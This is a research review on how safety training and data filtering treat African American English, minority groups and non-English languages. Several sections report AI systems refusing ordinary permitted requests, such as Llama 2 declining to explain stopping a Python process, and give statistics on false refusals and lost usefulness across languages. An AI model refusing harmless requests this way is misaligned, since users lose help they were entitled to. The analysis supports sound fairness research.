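Perplexity is very sensitive to words that a model has nearly ruled out, so the ratio doesn't mean the model wrote 400 times worse. For example, if each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 1/20 and detoxification makes one of them a million times less likely, the sentence's perplexity rises from 20 to about 80. A few suppressed words could account for much of the ratio.

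Xu and colleagues had four detoxified versions of GPT-2 continue the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 50 white-aligned tweets. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four detoxification methods made the text less toxic, but they usually made the writing worse, especially after AAE prompts. Every detoxified model also tended to change the subject after AAE prompts. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. One of GeDi's AAE continuations began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

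A hundred prompts is a small sample, and crowdworkers who don't know AAE may judge its style poorly. But they need little knowledge of the dialect to notice that a reply is nonsense. Xu and colleagues also point to a similar fault in a commercial product, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### When people and classifiers disagree

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same pattern at DeepMind in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The original model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE. Training the model on data filtered with Perspective widened that gap. The original model had also predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered versions did worse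 on those about female actors.

The researchers then used tweets in each dialect as prompts. Perspective scored the continuations, and human raters judged a sample of them.

| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

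The Perspective rows give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic, while the human rows give the average toxicity of single continuations. The gaps between dialects can be compared across the two scales, though the values themselves can't be compared directly. Perspective scored text generated from AAE prompts as more toxic both before and after filtering, but human raters found similar levels for both dialects.

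However, each human-rated figure is based on only 100 continuations, with standard errors of up to 0.04, so the ratings could have missed a real difference of the size Perspective's scores showed. The highest-scoring texts are better evidence that Perspective misjudges text. Among texts generated after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of those that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would mostly have removed harmless text.

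Welbl and colleagues also proved that perplexity can hide this kind of damage. If a filter always accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, and a text has n tokens, then

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε)/n

Suppose a filter accepts a quarter of all texts and rejects every one that mentions a female actor unless nothing else is available. The model would almost stop writing about actresses, but its loss on a 50-token text would rise by at most 0.028, which raises perplexity by less than 3%.

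They nonetheless say that the trade-off between toxicity and coverage of minorities is "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly if researchers can build less biased classifiers.

### Newer toxicity classifiers

These models were small and are now old, and their classifiers learned from crude labels on online comments. Developers now rely much more on safety training, which rewards good answers instead of suppressing suspicious words. The exact figures from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. The same problem could still occur, though, if newer classifiers also react to dialect.

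Some filters treat dialects differently from standard English, but not all in the same direction. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested three filters on prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard English into five other varieties, including African American English (AAE).

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, standard English | Harmless prompts flagged, AAE | Harmful prompts caught, standard English | Harmful prompts caught, AAE |
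|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T (2022) | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard (2024) | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

The two open filters block prompts in AAE more often than prompts in the other variety, whether the prompts are harmful or harmless. OpenAI's filter hardly ever blocks a harmless prompt in either variety, but it misses slightly more harmful prompts in AAE.

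NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of harmless prompts in Chicano English but only 8.0% in Jamaican English, about half its rate for standard English.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were just reacting to unusual spelling. They added random typos to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the AAE versions did, by a measure of similarity in meaning. The typos left NSFW-T's false positive rate almost unchanged. The study's weak point is that no native speaker checked the AAE prompts. One that asks for "soft light comin' through da window" may be closer to a caricature than to anything a user would type.

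Another open classifier, toxic-bert, gives a similar result on real tweets. In *How AI Fails* (2025), Ghimire reports an average toxicity score of 0.28 for 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 for 10,000 in standard English. This is weaker evidence of error, because the two sets of tweets covered different topics and nobody checked which ones were toxic.

### The models that score answers during training

Much of today's safety training uses a reward model in the role that the toxicity classifier had for GPT-2. The reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores the chatbot's answers during training, so if its scores are wrong for a dialect, the chatbot can learn the same error.

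In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

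Some of the new errors concerned safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN. When the prompt and answers were in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Bias against a dialect can therefore make a model less safe as well as less useful.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English answers than to AAE answers when the prompt was in AAE. Training a chatbot with these models would push it towards standard English, whatever dialect the user wrote in.

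It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AAE itself and how much to clumsy machine translation. On 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. But those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models aren't normally given.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models, including newer ones, and found no uniform penalty for AAE. Each model scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in both AAE and standard English. Scores were slightly higher for standard English on algorithm problems and slightly higher for AAE on logic and planning problems. In one model family, the average preference reversed between the base and instruction-tuned versions.

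These results don't contradict those in *Rejected Dialects*, because Yang changed only the dialect of the question. A reward model could treat AAE questions fairly and still favour answers in standard English. The evidence gives reason to worry that current reward models are inconsistent and may steer users towards standard English. It doesn't show anything like the near-total suppression of AAE that GeDi caused in GPT-2.

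### What better labels would fix

Bad labels are only one possible cause of a biased classifier. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) also mentions who comments online and how researchers choose the comments to label.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried correcting only the labels in the training data. They had GPT-3 translate African American English (AAE) tweets that had been labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier found the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. A classifier trained on the corrected data wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, down from 16.8%. On a separate set of tweets, the gap between the percentages of Black and white authors' tweets that were flagged fell from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

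Automatic debiasing methods that kept the old labels did less well than relabelling. The best of them on AAE tweets reduced the false positive rate to 13.7% but left the gap between authors at 5.3 points. Relabelling left a gap of 3.7 points, but perfect labels might leave a different one, because the correction was crude and the researchers agreed with only 84% of a sample of the changes.

Some of the bias would remain even if every label were correct. On Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. By Chouldechova's formula, a classifier with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups would wrongly flag harmless comments containing "gay" about 13 times as often as harmless comments in general. The developer could reduce these errors by making the classifier better at using context, which was the purpose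 of the extra Wikipedia passages.

A scarcity of dialect text in training data is another cause of uneven false positive rates. Kim and colleagues trained their own classifier on prompts that kept the same label in every dialect, so none of the dialects had worse labels than standard English. When the classifier was trained on standard English alone, its false positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. But the task was unusually easy, with accuracy close to 100%, and classifying real comments would probably require more dialect data.

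Language models also predict AAE less well before any safety training. Yang measured this in nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the average difference in loss was 0.56, which makes perplexity about 75% higher on AAE. Training on the AAE and standard English versions of the same problem also changed a model's parameters less similarly than training on two unrelated problems in standard English. Poor toxicity labels can't directly cause the higher loss on AAE, because base models learn to predict text rather than labels, although developers may have used a classifier to help filter the training data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six recent models all had lower perplexity on a standard English continuation than on an AAE one, even after a passage in AAE.

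Some texts have no single correct label, because whether they are abusive depends on who says them. Black speakers, for example, have reclaimed certain slurs as friendly forms of address. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, even where a person safely could. A label that is correct for someone's tweet may therefore be wrong for the same sentence from a chatbot.

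It is also unclear how often a chatbot should write in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Those users would want a model to understand AAE perfectly but answer in standard English.

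## What is lost when training data is filtered for toxicity

Deleting abusive pages from the training data reduces harmful output, but filters delete harmless pages too. If they delete a larger share of the pages written by or about a minority group, the model learns less about how people in that group speak or who they are.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word blocklist, which deletes every page that contains a listed word, such as a slur or a sexual term. It ignores context, but *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that people can discuss a slur without abusing anyone. Some developers also block whole websites by address.

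A toxicity classifier scores whole texts instead of looking for single words, but it can still remove harmless text written in a dialect that its annotators mistook for abuse.

Quality classifiers are meant to remove badly written or useless pages. A developer picks a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, trains a classifier to tell it apart from random web pages, and keeps the pages that most resemble the reference. Hardly anyone writes encyclopedia articles in African American English (AAE), so the classifier can give pages in that dialect lower scores. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* argues that favouring any collection implies a view about whose language is good. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of high school newspapers in which GPT-3's quality filter preferred text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

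Finally, language identification estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and the developer deletes pages that score below some threshold. Lucy and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to identify who ran it and where. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Topic explains some of this, because many East Asian sites describe products and equipment, which filters tend to score low. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English, but the names of people, places and products lowered their scores.

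The real gap may be larger because the study excluded pages that another language filter had rated less than 50% likely to be English.

### How a filter shrinks a dialect's share

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents in standard English and 10,000 in a minority dialect. A filter removes 5% of the standard English documents and 30% of the dialect documents, and two more filters then each remove the same proportions of what is left.

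| | Standard English | Minority dialect | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.99% |
| After one filter | 950,000 | 7,000 | 0.73% |
| After two filters | 902,500 | 4,900 | 0.54% |
| After three filters | 857,375 | 3,430 | 0.40% |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of dialect documents to standard ones by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. In practice, the ratio would probably fall more slowly, because real filters overlap and the first has often already deleted documents that the second would remove.

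The developer could protect the dialect's share by removing 30% of each group's documents. The share would stay at 0.99%, but the model would still have only 7,000 dialect documents to learn from, and it would lose 300,000 standard ones. The share also doesn't reflect what kind of text the filter deleted. If all 3,000 of the dialect documents it originally removed were threats, the filter did what the developer wanted, but if they were recipes and football talk, the model lost useful text with no benefit.

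### Text by a group and text about it

Text written by members of a group is not necessarily about that group. A recipe in African American English (AAE) was most likely written by a Black person, but it may not mention Black people. An encyclopedia article about the civil rights movement is about Black Americans, but it is in standard English and anyone could have written it.

Removing a recipe written in African American English (AAE) from the training data makes the model slightly worse at predicting the dialect, which can widen the gap between how well it works for people who use AAE and for others. If the filter removes an article about Black Americans, the model has less information about them and could leave them out of the text it generates. However, some text about a group attacks that group, and a toxicity filter is meant to remove such attacks.

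Some text belongs to both kinds, such as a gay man's blog about his marriage. Most studies of filtering measure only one kind, though, and results for one can't stand in for results for the other.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-known evidence concerns C4, a collection of web pages that Google engineers built from an April 2019 crawl and used to train a model called T5. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, they deleted any page containing a word from a list of more than 400. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed.

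In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which is under 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a dialect-detection program labelled as African American English (AAE) and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled as white-aligned English. The program estimates a text's dialect from patterns in 60 million tweets and US census data.

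Among pages that named a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, those with words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more likely to be deleted than those with words for race or ethnicity. Some of the deleted pages discussed same-sex marriage. In a hand-checked sample of 50 documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the pages in this small sample were therefore the kind the engineers had wanted to remove.

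The blocklist removed much more than sexual content. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into clusters by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data at all.

The 42% figure is uncertain because the dialect program often mislabels pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three AAE speakers with training in linguistics to read C4 pages that the same program had labelled as AAE. The readers found features of AAE in fewer than half of them, and in only 23% of those labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Such pages may contain more blocklisted words than ordinary AAE does, which would inflate the removal rate.

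The blocklist also can't be the main reason AAE is scarce in C4. Deas and colleagues put its share at 0.11% of pages without the blocklist and 0.07% with it.

### Newer filters and African American English

Deas and colleagues measured the share of AAE in 12 open training corpora, most of them newer than C4. RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering, had the highest share, at 0.18%. FineWeb had 0.03%, and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, had 0.0009%. FineWeb-Edu's filter is based on educational value rather than toxicity, so a developer who fixed every toxicity classifier could still lose nearly all the AAE at this step.

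Thirteen of 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality favoured white-aligned English over AAE when tested on pages from RedPajama-v2. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters trained to prefer Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAE.

This is good evidence of a common tendency but not of its size. The researchers compared average scores, which don't show how many pages fall below a developer's threshold. They also chose pages that the dialect program had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and in C4 the human readers had found AAE in less than a third of such pages. Some of the low scores may therefore have gone to lists of search terms, which a quality filter ought to reject.

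A second test used tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, so most of its text did not depend on the dialect program. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the transcripts. But the web has few such transcripts, so this does little to preserve natural AAE in training data. Deas and colleagues suggest that a developer's choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

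*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, also points to quality filters. It compared the scores that training-data filters gave to sentences using each slang term with how well a small language model trained on that data predicted the term. The model's performance correlated with the quality scores but not significantly with the toxicity scores. This is only a correlation in one model, but it is a reason to check the quality filter before blaming the toxicity classifier.

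### When more text is no gain

A larger share of AAE would not help a model learn the dialect if the extra text caricatured it. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 dialect documents in the invented corpus are parodies. A filter that removed exactly those would cut the dialect's share from 0.99% to 0.79%, but the model would learn the dialect better.

Of the C4 pages in which the readers found features of AAE, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by humans. Others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the C4 pages labelled as AAE shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but few people write to a chatbot in the style of lyrics.

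Of the AAE texts that the blocklist left in, the readers judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the text it removed, so the blocklist partly worked. The stereotype figures are unreliable because the readers agreed with one another on that question no more often than they would by chance.

### Mentions of women and formerly colonised peoples

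In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) studied text about people rather than by them. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see how developers filter out harmful content. The reports have become vaguer over time, and those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, didn't mention such filters. Outside researchers therefore have to test the filters that developers have published, which may differ from the ones behind the most widely used chatbots.

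The researchers ran seven published filters on web pages from August 2024. Each of their five samples had about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, an open database that records facts such as gender and birthplace. The table shows the percentages of mentions that six of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

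| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality, compared with pages linked on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

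The blocklist and the toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, with no consistent pattern by origin. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women less visible in training data. But the effect on the overall mix is small. C4's blocklist would reduce women's share of mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%. The quality filter based on Reddit links would raise it to about 24.7%, because it removes mentions of men at a higher rate.

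These rates are for single sentences. C4's filter deleted a whole page if it contained even one listed word, so it would have removed more mentions than the table shows.

Part of the difference between men and women comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed. A developer could reasonably want to delete many of those sentences, but deleting a performer's biography along with the advertisements would be a mistake.

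Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The quality filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

### The 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues reported much larger differences between groups. They tested C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list and two toxicity classifiers on sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of the world. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those about women, compared with 47.3% of those about men. Among the sentences about Central Americans, it flagged 99.3%.

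These are not the shares of all such sentences that the blocklist would remove. The researchers calculated them only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. An invented case shows how misleading this can be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that mention the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentences that any filter flags | 10 | 100 |
| Sentences that the blocklist flags | 8 | 50 |
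| Blocklist's rate among flagged sentences | 80% | 50% |
| Blocklist's rate among all sentences | 0.8% | 5% |

The blocklist removes six times as much text about group B as about group A, yet by the audit's measure it treats group A worse. The audit's figures show that the blocklist, rather than another filter, caught most of the flagged sentences about transgender people, but they can't show how much text about this group a developer would lose.

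The filters' results also differed. One toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of the passages about Central Americans, and the other flagged 0.4%. The Hatebase list has no slurs aimed at transgender people, so it flagged a smaller share of sentences about them than about cisgender people.

In the audit's other main finding, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. These included a harmless description of how to examine a wart and praise for a film's Black drag queen as one of its most compelling characters. Deleting sentences like these is hard to defend. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% isn't an error rate for ordinary web text. Two students also can't represent everyone the sentences describe, and they sometimes disagreed with each other.

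The filters also missed harmful text. Among about 257,000 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, a separate safety model marked 2,948 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of a group, though some of these are probably false positives.

### What filtering achieves

The strongest argument for filtering toxic text out of training data is that models then generate less of it. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering C4 by toxicity score reduced a model's toxicity more than C4's own blocklist did, and that stricter filters tended to reduce it further.

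*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured the effects of toxicity filtering by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the full dataset.

| Filter | Data removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, lenient | 5% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier, moderate | 14% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
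| Toxicity classifier, strict | 24% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity classifier, very strict | 39% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 21% | −26% | −1.8% | not given |

The moderate classifier reduced toxic output almost as much as the word list while deleting a third less text. That is a good reason to prefer classifiers, even apart from the word list's effect on pages about gay people or medicine. Filtering for quality, however, increased toxic output by 7% to 11%, possibly because books score well for quality but contain a lot of strong language and sex.

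The losses were modest except under the strictest filter, and some of the decline in question answering may simply come from having less data. But averages like these can hide a large loss for a small dialect, as perplexity can. The benefits are also uncertain, because part of the measured drop in toxicity may come from the model writing less of the harmless text that the scoring program rates as toxic.

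These models also had no safety training. A developer who adds it later may need less filtering, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that some toxic training text made a model easier to detoxify afterwards.

### Repairing the losses

Missing text by a group and missing text about it need different fixes. More encyclopedia articles on Black history wouldn't teach a model African American English (AAE), because the articles are in standard English. More conversations in AAE would help with the dialect but might include little about Black history.

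To recover a group's lost text, a developer could measure what share of each dialect's text each filter removes and look for better sources, such as transcripts of ordinary speech. Identifying the language of each paragraph separately could save the English on pages that mix languages. Deas and colleagues want AAE speakers to help choose the sources, partly because collecting their writing without consent could expose private information. Some people would rather keep their work out of training data, as Lucy and colleagues note, so not every deletion is a loss to the writer.

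To keep text about a group, a filter has to distinguish discussion of the group from attacks on it. Adding Wikipedia passages to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did, is one way to teach a classifier the difference. Stranisci and colleagues suggest that anyone who releases a blocklist should also publish how often it flags text about different groups. Those rates would be useful only if they were calculated over all the text about each group, including the sentences that no filter flags.

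## Unequal refusals and loss of usefulness across languages and groups

After safety training, a model may make false refusals, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Llama 2 how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. The model replied that it couldn't explain how to harm or kill any living being.

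A loss of usefulness can also be harder to see than a refusal. A model might answer a question about household chemicals but leave out half the useful advice, and the user would have no way of knowing. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss the omission too.

Safety training meant to prevent harmful output creates a service gap if it increases refusals or reduces usefulness more for speakers of some languages, or for requests about some groups, than for others. To show this, researchers have to separate the effect of the training from gaps that existed before it.

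### Comparing a model with and without safety training

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models with modified versions that no longer had their safety training's refusal behaviour. Both versions of a model answered the same harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" in a language L is the share of cases in which the version without safety training won:

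cost(L) = P(version without safety training judged more helpful | L)
extra cost(L) = cost(L) − cost(English)

A model that is weak in Thai should be weak in both versions, so comparing them largely cancels out that weakness.

The researchers took 100 prompts from each of three tests for false refusals and had GPT-4o translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The judge saw each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, because a judge can favour whichever comes first. The table shows the loss of helpfulness in each language, averaged over the three tests. A score of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful.

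| Language | Gemma-3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.5% | 28.4% | 50.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 33.6% | 34.0% | 44.1% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 37.6% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 36.9% | 41.4% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 37.6% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 43.8% |
| Thai | 38.6% | 40.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the penalty is consistently higher for people who use languages other than English. This holds for Gemma-3, where the penalty averages 19.3 percentage points higher outside English, and for Qwen2.5, where it averages 10.9 points higher. But for Llama-3.3 the average difference is only 0.6 points, and for Qwen3 the penalty is 10.3 points lower outside English.

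The word "cost" is also a little misleading, because all the scores for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 are below 50%, meaning the judge preferred the safety-trained version more often in every language. Its advantage was smaller outside English. Part of that advantage may come from damage the researchers did when they removed refusals from the modified versions. Without safety training, Gemma-3 scored 2.5 points lower on ordinary tasks in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in the other five languages. The larger drop outside English would tend to widen the safety-trained version's advantage there, so it can't easily explain why the researchers found a smaller one.

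The verdicts of the judge model, GPT-5-mini, mostly matched those of people. Three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, judged about 100 pairs of answers in their own language and agreed with the model about 77% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When both the person and the model picked a winner, they chose the same one 88% to 93% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie. A second model, GPT-5.2, found similar gaps between languages. However, no native speaker checked the judgments in Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese.

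A more serious problem is that some of the prompts may not be harmless. One is a request for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. Llama-3.3 refused, and the judge, which was told to ignore safety policies, rated the refusal much worse than an answer. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), an AI judge rated about 20% of the prompts in OR-Bench, the source of two of the three tests, as harmful and deserving refusal. Some of the measured loss of usefulness is therefore safety training working as intended. But a model that refuses such a prompt in Thai and answers it in English still treats its users unequally.

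### Less protection at a higher cost

Yoon and colleagues found that many languages suffered a "double penalty" from safety training, with less protection than English and a greater loss of usefulness. They measured protection as the drop in unsafe answers to hostile prompts from the model version without safety training to the version with it.

Safety training reduced Llama-3.3's unsafe answers from 30.5% to 7.9% in English, but only from 33.7% to 15.2% in Arabic. The loss of usefulness was also 4.6 points greater in Arabic.

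By the paper's figures, nine of the 15 combinations of a non-English language with Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.3 had both a greater loss of usefulness and weaker protection than in English. But the difference in protection was often tiny. Gemma-3 accounts for four of the nine, and in each of them the drop in unsafe answers was at most 2.2 points smaller than in English. For Qwen2.5, the drop was slightly larger in Chinese, Arabic and Korean than in English. For these two models, the evidence of a greater loss of usefulness is much stronger than the evidence of weaker protection.

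### Answers that leave things out

Refusals explain much of the extra loss of usefulness on the hardest prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts chosen to be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, Gemma-3 refused 22% of the prompts in English and 33% to 53% in the other five languages.

Refusals explain less of the loss of usefulness on easier prompts. On the main OR-Bench test, Gemma-3 refused 1% of prompts in English and 5% to 8% in the other languages, but its loss of usefulness rose from 7.5% in English to between 24% and 33% in the others. Most of that increase must come from cases in which the model answered but the judge found the other version's answer more helpful.

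Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the judge's reasons for preferring one answer when neither version refused. The judge most often preferred an answer because it was easier to act on or covered more of the subject. Accuracy and clarity were the next most common reasons. One prompt asked how to check that security cameras were working. Qwen2.5 listed ten steps, and its version without safety training listed 14, including a test of the alarm connection. The judge slightly preferred the longer list. A difference that small could be chance, since a model's lists can vary in length when it answers the same question twice.

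The judge's scores may be biased toward longer answers. When the researchers kept only pairs of answers of similar length, the extra loss of usefulness outside English fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 points for Qwen2.5, so length accounts for about 30% of the extra loss.

They also tested the models on 300 ordinary requests unrelated to safety. On these, the gap disappeared for Qwen2.5 and fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3. This is the best evidence that the gap comes mainly from how safety training makes models handle sensitive subjects, although about a third of Gemma-3's gap seems to have some other cause.

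### When a low cost means little protection

Suppose safety training changes a model's behaviour in English but not in Thai. The original and safety-trained versions would be equally helpful in Thai, so each would win 50% of helpfulness comparisons. If the training made the model overcautious in English, the original might win 58% of comparisons there. Thai speakers would be better off by this measure, but the safety-trained model would also be more willing to help someone write a threat in Thai than in English.

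Yoon and colleagues think this explains the Qwen3 results. To test the idea, they trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One version also learned from an additional 20,000 ordinary examples in the same languages, and the other from 20,000 safety examples, all in English. The loss of usefulness was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the other languages, with 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.5% in Chinese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. They left out Korean because the small models often wrote it badly.

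English-only safety data thus reduced usefulness more in English than in other languages, apparently because the safeguards engaged less in those languages. This can't fully explain the difference, because safeguards that did nothing would leave the measure of lost usefulness at about 50%, and the scores outside English were well below that. Either the safety examples must have made the answers more helpful in those languages, or the extra ordinary examples must have made the other version's answers worse. The two versions' extra examples differed in language and quality as well as in whether they concerned safety.

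The released Qwen3 32B model also doesn't fit the explanation very well. Without safety training, it gave unsafe answers to 75% to 79% of hostile prompts in each of the six languages. With safety training, the rate was 6.7% in English, 10.2% in Korean and 7.9% or less in the other four. The training was a little less effective in Korean, but it clearly worked in every language.

These results are a problem for the claim that safety training reduces usefulness more for non-English users. The loss was greater for non-English users in two of the four models, differed little in one, and was greater for English users in the other. The effect depends on the model and probably on the languages in its safety data. A developer could equalize the losses by weakening protection in the languages with larger losses, so a measure of lost usefulness is hard to interpret without a measure of safety.

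Some small models have very little protection outside English. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 test prompts in English but only 7% in Somali, while Gemma-2-9B refused all of them in English and 60% in Somali. A model that rarely refuses anything in Somali will also have few false refusals in Somali, so a low false-refusal rate does not show that it protects Somali speakers.

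### English and Swahili

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences in English and the same sentences in Swahili. Each sentence combined one of 50 templates, such as "A ... is known for", with a social group. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

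Of the 169 refusals, 104 were for prompts about race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these are probably shares of all the refusals. Each group had 50 sentences, so its refusal rate must be a multiple of 2%, whereas 30, 20 and 15 refusals out of 169 round to the published percentages. The actual refusal rates would then be 60%, 40% and 30%, which is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to write about those groups.

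Zhang and colleagues call the prompts neutral and the refusals false. The prompts contain no insults, but a sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" is hard to finish without generalising about Black people. GPT-5.2's completions contained stereotypes in 43.4% of cases in English and 44.8% in Swahili. It is defensible to decline some of these prompts, but hard to justify doing so only in English.

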